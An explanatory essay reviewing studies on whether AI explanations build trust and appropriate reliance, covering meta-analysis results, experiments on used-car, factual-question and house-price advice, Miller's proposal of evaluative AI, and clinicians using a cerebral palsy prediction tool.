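Companies often hope that explanations will make people trust their systems. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call this correlation moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper. The results varied widely between studies.

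Who built a tool can matter more to people's trust in it than an explanation does. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

A stronger correlation between explainability and trust would not necessarily be better. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. An explanation that makes people trust an unreliable model more does harm, and one that reveals a mistake should make people trust that prediction less.

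Trust also differs from reliance, which is what people do with a system's advice, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly just because it tends to agree with them. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice.

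A person's final answer doesn't always show whether the model's advice influenced it. If a doctor and a model both diagnose pneumonia correctly, the doctor may have followed the model or may have already known. In many recent experiments, researchers therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. The researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

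Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. They list explanations based on features or examples as having no effect. One method that helped was *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by requiring them to answer first. But 20 of the 22 studies used novices, often on unfamiliar tasks, so the results may not apply to a doctor or an experienced loan officer.

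### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them recognise bad advice. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, of which 75 are right. Without explanations, the officer follows 60% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the officer finds the recommendations more convincing and follows 80% of each.

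| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 45 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 55 |
| With explanations | 60 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 65 |
| Following every recommendation | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75 |

The officer makes ten more correct decisions but catches only half as many of the model's mistakes. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped, although the officer would have been even more accurate by following every recommendation.

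In general, if a share p of the advice is right and explanations raise agreement with right and wrong advice by the same amount, t, then accuracy changes by

pt − (1 − p)t = (2p − 1)t

Here, that is (1.5 − 1) × 0.2, or ten percentage points. If only 40% of the advice were right, the same explanations would lower accuracy from 48% to 44%.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something similar. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 real listings with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

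Among participants who received only the model's overall verdict, adding a written explanation raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points, from 61.8% to 63.9%. Among those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, adding an explanation raised the share by 3.8 points, from 63.1% to 66.9%. Mishra and colleagues call this share "appropriate reliance", but it is the same as accuracy, so it rises whenever people agree more often with advice that is usually right.

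They therefore also analysed right and wrong advice separately. Across both groups, explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment provides no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. As in the example, people would have done better by always following the advice, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

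The separate verdicts had a clearer drawback when those from the photographs and the specifications agreed. People who could see the agreement followed correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). They seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the advice was correct, but the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was correct equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice.

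Mishra and colleagues suggest that neither addition gave people new evidence about the car. Learning how a system reached its advice doesn't help someone who can't check whether the advice is right.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Each question came with a language model's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The explanations justified the answer but did not describe how the model had produced it.

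| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues tested people on questions that most get wrong on their own, so overall accuracy was low. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, even though they clicked on the sources only about a quarter of the time. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.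 An explanation can therefore help people catch a mistake if it contains something they can check.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, blames results like these on the practice of giving people a recommendation and then defending it. Miller illustrates the problem with two hypothetical friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the points for and against it. Most decision-support systems work like Bluster, but when Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

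Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. They may then accept it too readily, or reject it and get no further help. A contrastive explanation doesn't solve this, because it gives reasons for the recommended option and against the alternatives. Miller still holds the earlier view that people want contrastive explanations, but explaining why a model chose P rather than Q is a different task from helping someone decide between them.

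Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the system need not recommend anything. The user chooses a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions distinguishes seven conditions and highlights the three most likely without ranking them. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can look at the other conditions in the same way.

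Part of the argument for evaluative AI comes from research on how experts make decisions. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to make it easier to look for that evidence.

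Miller recommends this approach for decisions where the stakes are medium or high, a person is accountable and there is time to think. A lender that processes thousands of routine applications a day might do better with recommendations. Miller also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting or rejecting one.

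### Testing evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a system of this kind for house prices. It calculates the *weight of evidence* that each feature of a house, x, provides for a hypothesis, h, such as a high price:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose that 60% of expensive houses are new, compared with 20% of other houses. New houses are three times as common among expensive houses as among others, so being new has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. If 10% of expensive houses and 40% of others are in a poor location, a poor location has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4. A new house in a poor location has a total of −0.3, slightly against a high price. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent within each price category.

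In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, were low, medium or high. Everyone saw six features of each house. One group also saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price category it referred to. The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three categories, without a recommendation. The researchers had chosen houses for which the model was wrong half the time.

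| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, recommendation hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: same answer as the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance: different answer from the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

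Over-reliance was about 20 percentage points lower in the evaluative group than in the group that saw recommendations, while under-reliance was nearly seven points higher. People who saw recommendations gave the model's answer 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, a gap of eight points. In the evaluative group, the figures were 76% and 53%, a gap of 22 points, so agreement was lower mostly when the model was wrong. Unlike the explanations in the used-car experiment, the evidence seems to have helped people tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

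The *Brier score* combines accuracy and confidence. It is the average of (c − a)², where c is a person's stated confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and a is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The evaluative group had the lowest, and therefore best, average, but the difference was small. Someone who stated 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25, which is better than any group's average.

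How useful this trade is depends on how often the model is right. Suppose people kept the same habits with a model that was right about 90 houses in 100. Those who saw recommendations would follow about 74 of the right answers and reject about 3 of the wrong ones, making 77 appropriate responses. The evaluative group would follow about 68 and reject about 5, making 73. By this count, recommendations would be better for any model that is right more than about 76% of the time. But people might behave differently with a better model, and following one wrong answer can do more harm than missing several right ones.

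In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence on all three prices mentioned it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when it was almost equally strong for two prices. People who saw evidence for a hidden recommendation often gave up on the evidence and relied on their own judgment of the features.

But the evidence came from the same model that made the mistakes. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in the evaluative group chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Hiding a model's recommendation doesn't protect people from its mistakes if the evidence makes the recommendation just as clear.

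Le and colleagues note that they tested laypeople on a single dataset with three options, so other tasks might give different results. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people in the UK judged whether a theme was present in a text. They worked alone, with recommendations in one of three forms, or with evidence and no recommendation. The researchers separately measured how well people could distinguish texts with the theme from texts without it and how readily they answered yes. As the title suggests, two designs can produce equally good performance while biasing people's answers in different ways, and comparing accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

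### A graph for three clinicians

Evidence from experts at work is rarer. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months with a team in Norway developing a system to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. Three hospital clinicians tried it on nine infants. The developers had assumed that the clinicians would want a technical explanation of the model. When the developers asked, the clinicians could not say what they wanted, so the team showed them only the predictions and waited for questions.

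For the second infant, the model predicted a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether the model and the clinicians were "thinking alike". The team later watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until all three saw the same thing. This gave the developers the idea of a graph that showed the predicted risk for every five seconds of the video.

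With the third infant, the overall risk was 8% and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part, saw a clenched fist, and decided it was probably a coincidence because there were no other signs. They kept using the graph this way, and the team's software developer concluded that explanation methods had not convinced them: "it is just the output."

Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as a form of evaluative AI because it let the clinicians compare the prediction with their own judgement. It is only a partial example, because the clinicians still received an overall risk score and the graph did not present evidence for and against each possibility. The graph also showed when the predicted risk rose but not what the model had reacted to. The clenched fist was the clinicians' own explanation, and the model may have responded to something else in those five seconds.

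The most revealing case was the eighth infant, for whom the model predicted a 76% risk after the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. One clinician wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and carried out a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely. The prediction led them to look again, but they did not give up their own judgement. Nobody could tell at the time whether they had relied on the model appropriately, because clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only when a child is one or two years old, and until then they could not know whether the graph or their own assessment was right.
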